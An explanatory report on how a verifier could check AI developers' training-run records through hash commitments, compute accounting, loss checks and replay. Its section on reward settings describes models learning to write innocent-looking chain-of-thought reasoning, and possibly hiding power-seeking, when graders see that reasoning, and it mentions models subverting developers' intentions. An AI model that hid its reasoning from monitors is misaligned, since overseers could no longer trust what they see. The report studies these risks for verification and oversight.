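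A developer may worry that the verifier will use its "random" choices to collect the most valuable material. The two sides can prevent this by generating a random number together. Each commits to a secret number, both then reveal their numbers, and the sum determines which batches the developer opens. Neither side can steer the result, because each fixed its number before seeing the other's. The verifier may still want to choose some batches itself, for instance from around a week when the training error jumped for no obvious reason. A sensible agreement would set one quota for random batches and another for batches the verifier chooses.

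### Hashes leave the building first

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working draft by Naci Cankaya, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applies the same order to an operating data centre. He assumes two hostile states that trust none of each other's chips, and he asks specialists to point out the draft's errors.

The verifier's network taps sit on the cables that connect the AI servers to the outside world and hash everything that passes. The taps are deliberately simple and cannot be reprogrammed. They send only hashes out of the building, while the data stays inside, where the developer must keep it or be able to reproduce it. An optical splitter gives the developer a copy of the taps' outgoing signal, and the developer recomputes the hashes from its own record of the traffic to check that the taps are sending nothing else.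 The developer also writes a manifest, a list of claims about what the servers were doing and which stretch of traffic belongs to which piece of work.

To check something, the verifier sends in a list of hashes. The developer must supply the matching data to a sealed computing environment in the same building, where each side has a computer it trusts. Both computers compare the data with the hashes and the manifest, repeat the declared computation and screen it against the agreed rules. They release a result only if their results match. If nothing is wrong, the verifier may get back only the hashes it sent in.

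This improves on a log that the developer hashes itself. The verifier's own device hashes the live traffic, so the developer cannot write a false history at the end of the month and commit to that. The verifier can also recheck old records with better software, so a developer that wants to hide something has to pass today's checks and guess what checks will exist years later.

The design suits running finished models better than training them. Cankaya's worked example follows one user's request and the model's answer. He leaves the internal network between the chips untapped because it is much faster, more expensive to tap and full of numbers that mean little on their own. Most of the traffic in a large training run crosses that network, so to check training, the verifier would have to depend more on committed checkpoints and the developer's account of its data.

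Using taps also requires site visits before the first hash is sent, because someone has to install them and inspect the cabling. Cankaya also assumes continuous monitoring of everyone who enters the data centre. A regulator that accepts hashes computed by the developer could start much sooner, but it would have weaker evidence.

### What a matching hash leaves open

When an opened batch matches the root, the verifier knows that the developer held that exact file when it made the commitment, but not that the developer trained the model on it. In the North Korean scheme, inspectors would check the records by entering the building and counting what was there. A training run is over by the time anyone looks at its records, so the nearest equivalent is replay, which means re-running part of the training to see whether the committed data leads from one checkpoint to the next.

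The verifier also learns nothing about a secret second run from commitments to the first. More subtly, a developer could commit to several versions of a record under separate roots and later open only the one that looks best. The developer with four weapons-test scores, for example, could commit to all four and open only the lowest. To prevent this, the verifier must keep a register of every commitment it receives and require the developer to explain each one.

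Philippe and colleagues describe how a state can sign each commitment in a series of regular declarations and include in it a hash of the previous one. This links the commitments in a chain, so the state cannot drop or replace one without detection. A developer that committed to every test attempt this way could still publish only its best result, but the other three attempts would be on the register.

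Committing to records first and disclosing them in stages works only if the developer keeps the records. An agreement must specify how long to keep them and treat a missing record as seriously as a false one. Lack of storage space should not be much of a reason to discard them. At four bytes a token, the 15 trillion tokens used to train the first Apertus models would take up 60 terabytes, which fits on a few hard drives.

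### A composite sequence for a training run

Six stages from different published proposals fit together into one sequence. The proposals were written for different purposes, and nobody has run the full sequence.

1. **Notice before the run.** The developer tells the verifier when it plans to start, how large the run will be, which chips it will use and which checkpoint it starts from. Daley's imagined agreement between the United States and China contains a duty to declare large runs in advance. The verifier gives the run a number, and every later commitment carries it.

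2. **Commitments during the run.** At fixed intervals, the developer commits to its data batches, checkpoints, code and settings. One of the rules that Cankaya suggests states might agree on would have developers commit every checkpoint, with the data used to reach it, to at least one independent body without revealing any of it.

3. **Summary records after the run.** The developer gives a short readable account of the total computation, the data sources, the interruptions and the safety tests. This does the job of Cankaya's manifest or New START's twice-yearly data, since the verifier needs claims to compare the evidence with.

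4. **Openings chosen by the verifier.** The verifier selects records after the developer has fixed them, as the warhead inspectors selected a missile.

5. **Replay.** Somebody re-runs selected parts of the training where both sides can trust the result. Harack and colleagues propose building a mutually verified data centre that could run such checks without exposing private data.

6. **On-site audit.** Andersson Sundén and colleagues would send inspectors in response to anomalies or a state's request, and on routine visits to the most important facilities.

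For a 90-day run with a million batches and weekly commitments, each week's tree would hold about 78,000 batches. By the end of the run, the verifier would have received 13 roots totaling 416 bytes. Together, the roots would fix the content and order of all the training data the developer had declared.

No one could detect forbidden data from the 416 bytes alone, though, because its hash looks like any other hash. To stop a forbidden run before the model is finished, some openings and replays have to happen during the run, perhaps a few hundred batches each week. The six stages then overlap, and the developer has to interrupt its engineers more often.

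### From a discrepancy to the next stage

Cankaya points out that covert cheating, a cosmic ray that flips a bit and a fault in the checking software can all produce the same mismatch. If the verifier treats every fault as a violation, the agreement will soon collapse, but the checks will deter nobody if the developer can always blame a fault. He wants both sides to agree beforehand on a procedure that requires more and more disclosure until they can attribute the problem to error or malice.

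His design already distinguishes between kinds of failure. A developer fails the challenge outright if it cannot produce a committed record or produces one that does not match its hash. The two sides have to investigate if the record matches but repeating the computation gives a different result, because the settings may be false, the equipment may be faulty, or the chips may have been doing something else. They also investigate if their trusted computers disagree.

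Many checks on training records will be less clear-cut than comparing hashes, because they will look for unusual patterns, which honest developers' records will sometimes contain. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 50 of 1,000 developers (5%) are in breach of a rule, and that a check flags 90% of violators and 10% of honest developers. The check would flag 45 violators and 95 honest developers, so 32% of the flagged developers would be in breach.

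A flag therefore raises the chance of a breach from 5% to 32%. That justifies a closer look, but an accusation would be wrong about two times in three. If the 140 flagged developers go on to a second check with the same error rates, it will flag about 40 of the violators and 10 of the honest developers, and the chance that a twice-flagged developer is in breach rises to 81%. This holds only if the errors of the two checks are independent. A badly configured logging program could trigger both, and the second flag would then add very little. The next stage should therefore use a different kind of evidence. After finding an odd pattern in a log, the verifier could open the batches from that week, then replay the training between two checkpoints, and then visit the machines and talk to the staff who ran them.

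Escalation also misses some violators at each stage. If each check catches 90% of the violators that reach it, two checks in a row catch 81% and three catch about 73%. Routine visits to developers that no check has flagged would catch some of the violators missed and help deter those who appear honest.

Frequent checks can wrongly flag most honest developers at some point. An honest developer with a 10% chance of a false flag each week has only about a 25% chance of getting through a 13-week run without one. The first step after a flag therefore has to take little effort and carry no stigma. A request for an explanation within a few days would be enough.

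Joint commissions under several US-Soviet treaties have done this kind of work. According to UNIDIR (2019), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, they resolved many technical issues, and their solutions sometimes made it politically easier to settle more serious disputes. UNIDIR adds that success often depended more on politics than on technical facts, above all on whether both sides still wanted the treaty to work.

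Andersson Sundén and colleagues are less willing to leave escalation to governments. They observe that states tend not to request a challenge inspection, a visit prompted by a suspected violation, when the suspect has a powerful ally. They propose an automatic trigger that sends inspectors when monitoring of computing facilities shows an anomaly, so that no state has to make an accusation. With the error rates in the example, two out of three such visits would go to honest developers. An automatic trigger would do less harm if it opened more records first and sent inspectors only if the anomaly remained unexplained. Each step would also need a deadline, because a developer that can spend a month answering each question may finish its training run before the inspectors arrive.

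## What can a verifier check from training records alone?

Suppose a developer has sent commitments throughout a training run, provided a summary at the end and opened the batches the verifier picked. The verifier cannot run the model or repeat any of the training, but it can check the arithmetic in these records. The numbers in a training log depend on one another, so a developer that falsifies one has to adjust several others to match.

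*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes the opponent to expect as a "covert adversary", which may gain from breaking a rule but will break it only if it can still appear compliant. Such a developer won't submit a log that contradicts itself. Checks on records mostly catch honest mistakes and careless forgeries, and they make careful forgery more work. Weekly commitments add to that work because the forger has to keep the false figures consistent before it knows how the run will turn out.

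### What a useful log contains

Shavit lists several properties that a verifier could determine by monitoring training, including total computation, the kind of data and the share of steps that used reinforcement learning. A verifier needs at least eight items to check these properties from records.

| Item | What the developer records | Claim it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | Total weights, and how many the model uses for each token | Amount of computation |
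| Tokens | Tokens processed at each step and in total | Amount of computation and of data |
| Step times | When each step began and ended | Amount of computation; whether the chips had time for other work |
| Loss | Prediction error on training text and on text kept out of training | How far the model has progressed |
| Restarts | Each stop, its cause, and the checkpoint used to resume | What happened in the missing hours |
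| Chip counts | Number and type of chips at work | Amount of computation; spare capacity |
| Data manifest | Datasets, versions, hashes and tokens taken from each | Absence of forbidden data |
| Reward settings | Graders used in reinforcement learning, and what each one reads | Absence of forbidden training methods |

Shavit points out that training a model for social benefit and training one for crime require the same hardware and differ at most in code and data. Chip counts and step times would look alike, so the verifier needs the data manifest and the reward settings to tell the two runs apart.

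### Estimating the computation

A simple formula gives the approximate number of arithmetic operations in a training run:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters here are the weights. When the model reads a token, each weight takes part in two operations, one multiplication and one addition. The program then works backwards through the network to calculate how to adjust the weights, which takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four more operations per weight.

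The formula leaves out the operations that relate each token to the ones before it, which become significant for very long texts. Many developers also save memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them later, which can raise the real figure from six operations per parameter per token to about eight. A rule that limits computation has to specify whether this repeated work counts.

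Take a dense model, meaning one that uses all its weights for every token, with 400 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training text:

6 × (4 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (1.5 × 10<sup>13</sup>) = 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations

The log lists 16,000 chips, each delivering 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, for a total of 6.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> a second. At that rate, the run should take 5.6 million seconds, or 65 days. If the log covers 100 days, 35 days are unexplained, which is enough time for the same chips to train another 400-billion-parameter model on 8 trillion tokens.

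If each chip delivered only 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, a quarter less, the declared run would take 87 days and leave only 13 unexplained. The throughput figure is also the developer's claim, and a developer hiding a second run has a reason to understate it.

The verifier can set an upper limit on throughput. Nvidia's H100, a chip many developers have used for training, has a theoretical maximum of about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at the usual precision. Sixteen thousand of them would need at least 26 days for this run, so a log that showed 20 days would be false. A lower limit is much harder to set, because an honest developer could get either of the two figures in the example, which are about 40% and 30% of the maximum.

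Step times provide a second way to calculate the same figure. If each step processes 16 million tokens, the run has 937,500 steps, which take six seconds each at the higher throughput and eight at the lower. If the log shows six-second steps, it must also show 35 days of stoppages, but a careful forger would write eight seconds throughout. Finding out which step time is right requires timing a few steps on the same equipment, which is possible during replay.

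The difference matters for compute accounting, Scher and Thiergart's term for showing that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. Suppose a treaty forbids undeclared runs above 10<sup>25</sup> operations. At the higher throughput, the 35 unexplained days would allow 1.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, enough for a forbidden run. At the lower throughput, only 13 days are unexplained, and they would allow about 5.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, so the verifier could rule out a forbidden run.

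### Where the estimate fails

Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, which divides much of the model into separate blocks of weights, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, on 14.8 trillion tokens. The model has 671 billion weights but uses about 37 billion per token. The formula gives 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations with the total weights and 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>, about 18 times fewer, with the active weights. To calculate the active weights, the verifier needs the architecture settings, which give the number of experts and how many the model selects for each token.

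Computation is harder to check for reinforcement learning because the model generates its own training material, and the developer may discard much of it. Generating each token takes about two operations per weight. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a problem, each 10,000 tokens long, and the developer trains it on four of them. Generating the attempts takes 320,000 operations per weight, and training on the four takes 240,000. A verifier that applied the formula only to the tokens used for training would miss more than half the computation.

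It would also miss the graders, which may be large models themselves. Chips often generate text less efficiently than they train, or wait for the longest attempt to finish, so running time is a less reliable guide to the number of operations. A useful log for this stage has to include the total number of tokens the model generated, including those in discarded attempts, and the size and workload of each grader.

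### A published run as a sample record

Meta published unusually full figures for a large dense model in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The model has 405 billion weights, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens with up to 16,000 H100 chips. The formula gives 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which matches the total Meta reported.

The chip time doesn't match as closely. At the throughput Meta reported for its full cluster, about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second per chip, the training should have taken 26.3 million chip-hours. Meta's model card, a short public description of the model, gives 30.8 million. The difference of 4.5 million chip-hours is enough to run 16,000 chips for nearly 12 days.

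The missing hours have ordinary explanations. Meta reported that productive training took up more than 90% of the time, so stoppages could account for up to 3 million of them. Training on longer texts ran more slowly, and the model card's total may include later stages. Nothing suggests that Meta hid a second run, yet its published figures leave about a seventh of the chip time unaccounted for. A verifier that treated such a gap as proof of cheating would accuse many honest developers.

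Meta's paper also gives a rough standard for restarts. The run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in one 54-day period, and Meta attributed about 78% of these stops to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. At the same rate, the 65-day run in the worked example would have about 500 unexpected stops. The developer would need to explain a log with only 20, though newer chips and better software may have changed the normal rate. The developer's own earlier runs would be a better standard if the verifier has records of them.

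A developer could also invent restarts to fill the missing time. If each of the 500 stops lasted 20 minutes, they would account for about seven days, far short of 35.

After a restart, training should resume from a checkpoint the developer has committed to, with the loss close to its value at that checkpoint. If the loss is suddenly much lower, the developer may have loaded weights that were trained further elsewhere.

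Real logs also contain small irregularities that a forger might not think to include. Meta's engineers noticed that training speed varied by 1 to 2% with the time of day, because the chips slowed slightly in the midday heat. A log with perfectly even step times would look odd, although a forger who had read Meta's paper could add the variation.

### Checking the loss

During pre-training, the loss measures how little probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. Researchers have found that loss falls fairly predictably as developers increase model size and data, and they call the fitted formulas scaling laws. The best known comes from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind, whose Chinchilla model gave Shavit's paper its title:

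loss = 1.69 + 406 / parameters<sup>0.34</sup> + 411 / tokens<sup>0.28</sup>

For the 400-billion-parameter model, the formula gives a loss of 1.82 with 15 trillion tokens and 1.84 with half as many. A developer that halved or doubled the declared amount of data would therefore change the expected loss by only about 1%. The constants come from DeepMind's text and methods, and the formula could easily be wrong by more than that for another developer. Declaring that the same model has 7 billion parameters would be riskier, because the formula gives 1.96 for a model of that size.

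A verifier would do better with a curve that the developer fitted to its own small runs and committed to before the large one. That would remove some of the differences in data and method, but the developer could still falsify the small runs. Shavit adds that in 2023 scaling laws could not yet reliably predict a model's capabilities.

Developers may soon make regulatory claims about loss itself. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes loss as a measure for comparing developers and informing shared safety standards. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's own figures as a first step. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that these figures fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model, and that he wants developers to agree on limits based on this measure and others.

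*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a member of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, who prefers loss to computation alone as a measure because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computation. A limit on computation would miss those gains.

InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that outsiders cannot check OpenAI's figures because the company measured them on its internal code. The result also depends on how a model divides text into tokens. If a model's total penalty on a passage is 200, its loss is 0.8 per token when the passage is divided into 250 tokens, but 0.5 when it is divided into 400. A developer subject to a limit would want its model to look weaker than it is, and could get a higher loss by choosing text that is harder to predict.

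The verifier can use the records to check that the developer used the same test file each time, by comparing hashes, and that the file doesn't appear in the training batches the verifier opens. To check the loss on that file, someone has to run the model on it.

### Checking the dates

The developer's computer sets the date on each log entry, but the verifier knows when each commitment arrived. At six seconds a step, the example run should complete about 100,000 steps a week and process 1.6 trillion tokens. If one week's commitment covers only half as many batches, the log should contain stoppages or slower steps that explain the difference.

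A record's arrival time shows only that the record existed by then. The developer might have done the training weeks earlier and used the declared time for something else. To limit how early the training could have happened, the verifier could send a random number each Monday and require the developer to use it to shuffle that week's data. The developer could not have known the order before Monday, but the verifier would need to replay the training to show that the model was trained in that order.

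Commitment times can also support a claim that a developer followed a procedure. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued in September 2026 that developers should have to prepare structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI would like these documents to become safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments about risk of the kind used in aviation. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* reported in November 2026 that the company had introduced them. If a developer commits to the document and later to the first batch of the resumed run, the verifier can confirm which came first, but it still has to read the document to judge the argument.

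### Reward settings and the chain of thought

Many models write out their reasoning step by step before they answer. Developers monitor this chain of thought for signs of cheating or harmful plans. If a grader sees the reasoning during reinforcement learning and gives lower scores when the reasoning looks bad, the model may learn to write innocent-looking reasoning without changing its behavior.

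OpenAI's September guidelines address this risk by stating that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The guideline covers future training, but a developer could make the factual claim that no automated grader received the chain of thought during a particular run.

Developers can accidentally give graders access to a model's chain of thought during training. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines OpenAI's disclosure that this happened in some of the training of its recent models. OpenAI found the problem after it built a system to detect it and scanned earlier runs. Anthropic had made a similar mistake, which exposed the reasoning in 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for three of its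 models.

A verifier with the reward settings would start with the template for each grader's prompt. If the template inserts the model's whole output, including the reasoning, then the claim that graders don't see the reasoning is false. A template that leaves out the reasoning is less conclusive, because other software may add text before the prompt reaches the grader. The verifier should therefore also ask for the stored text that graders received in randomly chosen episodes.

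Sampling would work well for catching a mistake of the size Redwood describes. The affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts by GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of OpenAI's models. If the verifier opened the grader inputs for 300 random attempts, it would have about a 99% chance of finding at least one that the affected grader scored. This works only if the developer keeps the inputs. OpenAI's guidelines recommend write-once storage for agent transcripts, which would prevent later edits but would not stop a developer from leaving records out at the start.

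It is much harder to establish whether such a mistake did any harm. Redwood's reviewer imagines a model that mentions a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, receives a lower score each time, and learns not to mention it. That would involve only 15 in every million attempts, and a sample of 300 would almost certainly miss them all. The reviewer puts the chance that the training suppressed such evidence at perhaps 3%, and broadly accepts OpenAI's view that the effect was small. But he finds the published evidence unconvincing if one assumes that the company chose it to persuade, and a rival state's verifier would have to assume that.

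In the same review, the reviewer needed to know how much reinforcement learning OpenAI had done in order to estimate how strongly the mistake could have changed the model. OpenAI treats that figure as commercially sensitive, so he had to work with a guess of ten trillion tokens.

Even if no grader ever saw a model's reasoning, training could have changed it in other ways. Redwood notes that rewarding a model's answers can affect how it reasons, and that a model trained on an earlier model's outputs may inherit that model's flaws. Checking a broader claim about training therefore takes more than reward settings. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, to assess the claim that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions. Besides training data and records of interventions, Apollo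 will get checkpoints, computing power for its own tests and access to researchers.

### Records signed by the training platform

A developer that writes its own training log can invent it from the start. *AIBoMGen* tries to prevent this by having the training platform write the record. An engineer uploads the data, the starting model and the settings through a restricted interface, but cannot run any other code on the machines. The platform trains the model in an isolated environment, records the software it used, and hashes the input and output files. It then signs the record with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the record came from the platform and that nobody has changed it since.

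Producing the record took about 0.4 seconds in the tests, whether training lasted 13 seconds or nearly four minutes. The tests ran on a single consumer graphics card, so they show that signing takes little time but not that the platform could handle a frontier run.

The platform restricts engineers to approved workflows, because someone who could run their own code might falsify the record. Frontier developers write their own training code and change it often, so they would need approval for each change before running it on the platform.

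The platform also has to be controlled by someone other than the developer, who could otherwise use the signing key to sign a false record. *AIBoMGen* suggests that a government consumer protection agency could back such a service, but for a frontier run the agency would have to control access to a cluster of thousands of chips. Other systems use special hardware to certify the training, which avoids some of these restrictions but requires both sides to trust the chips.

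A signed record also does not show that the data was acceptable. The researchers acknowledge that the platform would accept a deliberately biased or poisoned dataset in a valid format. The verifier would know exactly which file the developer used, but would still have to inspect its contents.

### Three gaps in data disclosure

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* argues that laws requiring developers to disclose their data often fail for three reasons, which it calls disclosure fallacies. All three are relevant to what a verifier should ask for.

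The specification gap is the difference between what a law is meant to achieve and what it requires developers to disclose. For example, a list of data sources does not show whether the training data included questions from a safety test. The paper considers membership access the minimum needed to check this. Membership access lets an outsider submit a text and learn whether the training data contains it.

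The enforcement gap arises when nobody checks the disclosures. The paper cites American food labels as a warning. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration tested random samples and found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content, and the responsible agencies later gave up random checks. California's law on AI training data puts no particular agency in charge of enforcement. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $2,500, but honest disclosure may expose a developer to much more expensive copyright claims.

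The impact gap appears when a disclosure is accurate but changes nothing. For example, a developer can list thousands of sources in no useful order, or describe its data as "publicly available online content". This is a smaller problem for an expert verifier than for the public, provided the verifier can demand a better answer.

The paper's most useful distinction for a verifier is between checking that the developer trained on the data it disclosed and checking that it left nothing out of the disclosure. The second check is very difficult unless the verifier already knows what to look for. Comparing token counts helps a little. If the manifest lists 14 trillion tokens and the log shows training on 15 trillion, the developer either repeated some data or left some out of the manifest. But if the developer replaced a declared dataset with a forbidden one of the same size, the totals would still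 match.

Searching the training data for exact phrases will miss a test question that someone has paraphrased or translated. Testing the finished model can wrongly suggest that a passage was in the training data, because models sometimes reproduce word for word a passage that was not there.

### Claims that records can and cannot settle

The table assumes that the developer committed to its records during the run and that the verifier chose which ones to open. "Support" means the claim passed a test it could have failed.

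| Claim | What would refute it | What would support it | What records do not address |
|---|---|---|---|
| The run stayed under a limit on computation | Active weights and committed tokens that imply a higher total | Matching figures for model size, tokens, step times and chips | Whether the logged throughput was real |
| The run contained no forbidden data | A forbidden item in an opened batch | Many random batches without one | Whether the model trained on the committed batches |
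| No automated grader saw the chain of thought | One stored grader input that contains it | Clean templates and a clean random sample of inputs | Whether other training changed the reasoning |
| The developer wrote its safety documentation before resuming the run | A commitment to the document that arrived after the first new batch | Commitments that arrived in the right order | Whether the safety argument is sound |
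| The model reached a certain loss | A committed log with a different figure | A consistent curve measured on one unchanged file | Whether the model would get that loss if someone tested it |
| The developer trained no other model | A commitment to another run | Too little unexplained chip time for one on the declared chips | Chips and data centres that the developer did not declare |

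## What does re-running parts of the training add?

A developer can commit to clean batches of data and still train its model on something else. Re-running parts of the training can test whether the declared data produced the weights. Training is a series of calculations, so the same starting weights, data and settings should give very nearly the same result, and different data should give a different one.

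### Replaying one segment

A segment is the stretch of training between two consecutive checkpoints. If the developer divides the 400-billion-parameter example model's 937,500 training steps into 1,000 segments, each has about 940 steps. The verifier checks one segment as follows.

1. After the developer has committed to its checkpoints and batches, the verifier picks a segment.
2. The developer opens the checkpoint at the start, the batches in between, the code and settings, and the checkpoint at the end. The verifier confirms that they match the commitments.
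3. The verifier loads the first checkpoint and runs the declared steps.
4. It compares the weights it gets with those in the second checkpoint.

For the last step, *SciCheck* (2026), a framework for verifying the training of neural networks, uses this measure:

error = distance between replayed and declared end ÷ distance between start and replayed end

To find the distance between two sets of weights, the verifier squares the difference for each weight, adds up the squares and takes the square root. If a segment moved the weights by 50 units and the two results are 0.05 apart, the error is 0.1% of the distance moved.

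The checkpoint has to hold the weights, the optimiser's state and everything else that affects the next step. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), which deals with cases where a customer pays someone else to adapt a model, lists the state of the random number generator, the position in the data and the position in the schedule for the learning rate, which scales how far each step moves the weights. If any of these is missing, an honestly reported segment can fail the check when it is re-run.

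A segment that passes shows that the declared data leads from the first checkpoint to the second, but not how the developer reached the first. If segment 400 is false, segments 401 to 1,000 can all still pass, because they build on the weights it produced. To detect the problem by re-running, the verifier has to pick segment 400.

### From ownership disputes to rules on training

Replay began as a way to settle who had trained a model. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed it so that an owner could prove its claim to a stolen model, and so that someone who spreads training across strangers' computers could check their work. The owner keeps its checkpoints and a list of which data went into each step. A verifier can then recompute any of the steps, and recomputing more of them gives more confidence but takes more computation.

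The original checks were meant to stop a thief who has the final weights but not the random choices made during training, and who wants to fake a training history with less computation than training takes. The argument was that working backwards from the final weights takes at least as much computation as training forwards. But Shavit notes that later papers demonstrated false records that passed these checks.

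In 2023, Shavit adapted the idea to enforcing rules on training. The problem is harder there because the suspect is the developer, which has the true transcript and can use it to prepare a false one. The developer may also be willing to spend more than the original run cost, perhaps twice as much, to hide a forbidden model. Shavit defined the task of proving that a transcript is the original, but left a provably secure method to future work.

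Shavit does identify some advantages for the verifier. A developer that must commit to its data and settings before training cannot yet know which weights it will have to explain. It also doesn't know every test the verifier will use, which he compares to the IAEA keeping some of its detection methods secret. He would also require every run to start from random weights that the verifier can regenerate from a short seed. Otherwise, a developer could report one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last ended.

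That rule would exclude honest projects such as Apertus 1.5, which continued from an earlier model. Jia and colleagues allow a run to start from existing weights if those weights have their own valid proof. The verifier then has to follow the chain of proofs back to a random start.

### Odds and costs

The chance of picking at least one false segment is

chance = 1 − C(N − k, s) / C(N, s)

where N is the number of segments, k the number of false ones, s the number the verifier replays, and C(N, s) the number of ways to choose s segments from N. With 10 false segments in 1,000, replaying 100 catches at least one about 65% of the time, and replaying 300 about 97%. With one false segment, replaying 300 catches it only 30% of the time.

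The verifier faces similar odds when it opens batches, but replay takes far more computation. Replaying 100 of the 1,000 segments takes a tenth of the original computation. For the example run, that is 3.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, slightly more than the formula gives for all of DeepSeek-V3's pre-training. Shavit expects developers to accept 1% extra computation much more easily than 20%.

Shorter segments reduce the computation needed for replay. Suppose the developer saves 100,000 checkpoints instead of 1,000, and 1% of the segments are false. Replaying 300 segments still gives about a 95% chance of catching a false one, but takes 0.3% of the training computation instead of 30%. The extra checkpoints need more storage, though. At 12 bytes per weight, for the weight itself and two running averages, each checkpoint of a 400-billion-parameter model takes up 4.8 terabytes, and 100,000 of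 them take up 480 petabytes. If the verifier chose segments weekly, the developer could delete the checkpoints for the rest, but nobody could replay those segments later.

Replaying segments that look suspicious might also save work. Xia and colleagues rank training steps by how unusual their reported loss change and weight-update size are. The auditor replays some top-ranked steps and some chosen at random. In 200-step runs on a 7-billion-parameter model, the top-ranked steps included 9 of 15 steps with a false learning rate but only 1 of 15 steps that the trainer had skipped.

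The ranking's effect on audit time was just as uneven. On a smaller model, it cut the time for an audit with the same chance of success by 49% and 67% in two tests with false learning rates. In a test with skipped steps, the top group contained none of the skipped steps, and the audit took 38% longer than one that chose steps purely at random. The researchers also set these audit sizes knowing where the false steps were. A real verifier wouldn't know, and a developer could smooth the figures it reports. Random choices should therefore remain a large part of any audit.

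### Cheap tests for every segment

A single false segment may join two unrelated training runs, and random replay will probably miss it. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) therefore developed tests that take little enough compute to run on every segment, and kept replay for the segments that fail them. They use the term "proof-of-training-data" for a protocol that proves which data produced a model. They assume that the verifier may see all the data and weights and will keep them secret.

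The first tool derives the random seed from the training data. The developer hashes every item in the dataset, joins the hashes to a small random number it chooses, and hashes the result to get the seed. The seed then determines both the initial weights and the order of the data. Anyone with the item hashes and the small number can repeat the calculation. Changing one bit of one item gives a new seed and an unrelated order, so a developer that later edits its dataset can't keep the order it used in training. It also can't design data to suit the weights at a particular moment, because it has to fix the data before it knows what those weights will be.

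The next test relies on a habit of language models. For a short time after a model has trained on a text, it predicts that text better than similar texts it hasn't seen. Choi and colleagues measure this as

memorisation = average loss on held-out texts − loss on this text

where the held-out texts come from the same dataset but play no part in training. If the developer really trained on the declared batches between two checkpoints, memorisation of those batches should jump at the second checkpoint and then slowly fade.

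To test this, the researchers trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text for 18,000 steps, saving a checkpoint every 1,000. Memorisation of each segment's data was, on average, highest at the checkpoint right after that segment. They found the same pattern in Pythia, a family of models whose makers published the exact data order, at sizes from 70 million to 1 billion parameters. The pattern was clearer in larger models, but weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate is low. Testing a 1% sample of the data was enough, and would add about 1.3% to the computation used for training.

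The verifier can also estimate the largest share of the declared data that the developer could have skipped. To do this, the verifier counts the declared texts whose jump in memorisation is small enough to fall within the range of the lowest 10% of held-out texts. About 10% of any skipped texts should fall in this range, because the model hasn't seen them either. So if only 2% of all the declared texts fall there, the developer can have skipped at most about a fifth of them. In the experiments, this test consistently distinguished honest segments from ones in which the trainer had skipped as little as 5% of the data.

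Hidden additions are much harder to detect. The verifier cannot measure memorisation of a text it doesn't have, and memorisation of the declared texts still looks normal. Choi and colleagues added undeclared material to one segment at a time, either 50% more web text or 5% computer code, and the memorisation test did not detect it. Replaying the segments did expose the additions, and the weights had also moved unusually far in those segments, so the verifier would have known which ones to replay. The researchers acknowledge that a modest addition to a few segments would escape all their tests, so the tests cannot detect small copyright violations or hidden backdoors.

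This is the most serious gap for a verifier concerned about forbidden data, because a developer may need only a small specialised dataset to teach a model about pathogens. Skipping declared data, by contrast, mainly helps a developer that wants to exaggerate its work.

| False transcript | What is false about it | Checks that can expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen starting point | The initial weights were not random | Recomputing them from the committed seed |
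| Data made to fit | The developer designed or reordered data to explain the weights | A data order that depends on the hash of the whole dataset |
| Glued runs | The transcript joins parts of two runs | A large jump in the weights; no memory of earlier declared data; replay across the join |
| Invented checkpoints | The developer calculated some checkpoints without training | No fresh memory of the declared data; replay |
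| Skipped data | The model did not train on everything declared | The limit from the memorisation test; replay |
| Hidden additions | The model also trained on undeclared data | Replay; an unusually large change in the weights |
| One run reported as several | The declared starting weights came from earlier training | A random start, or a verified transcript for the earlier training |

Choi and colleagues warn that a combination of these could defeat checks that catch each one separately. Their evidence is experimental and does not prove that the tests will hold.

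### Why honest replays disagree

Computers keep a fixed number of digits and round off the rest, so a sum can depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 100 + 0.4 + 0.4. Adding from left to right, it gets 100.4, rounds to 100, and does the same again, so the answer is 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds to 101.

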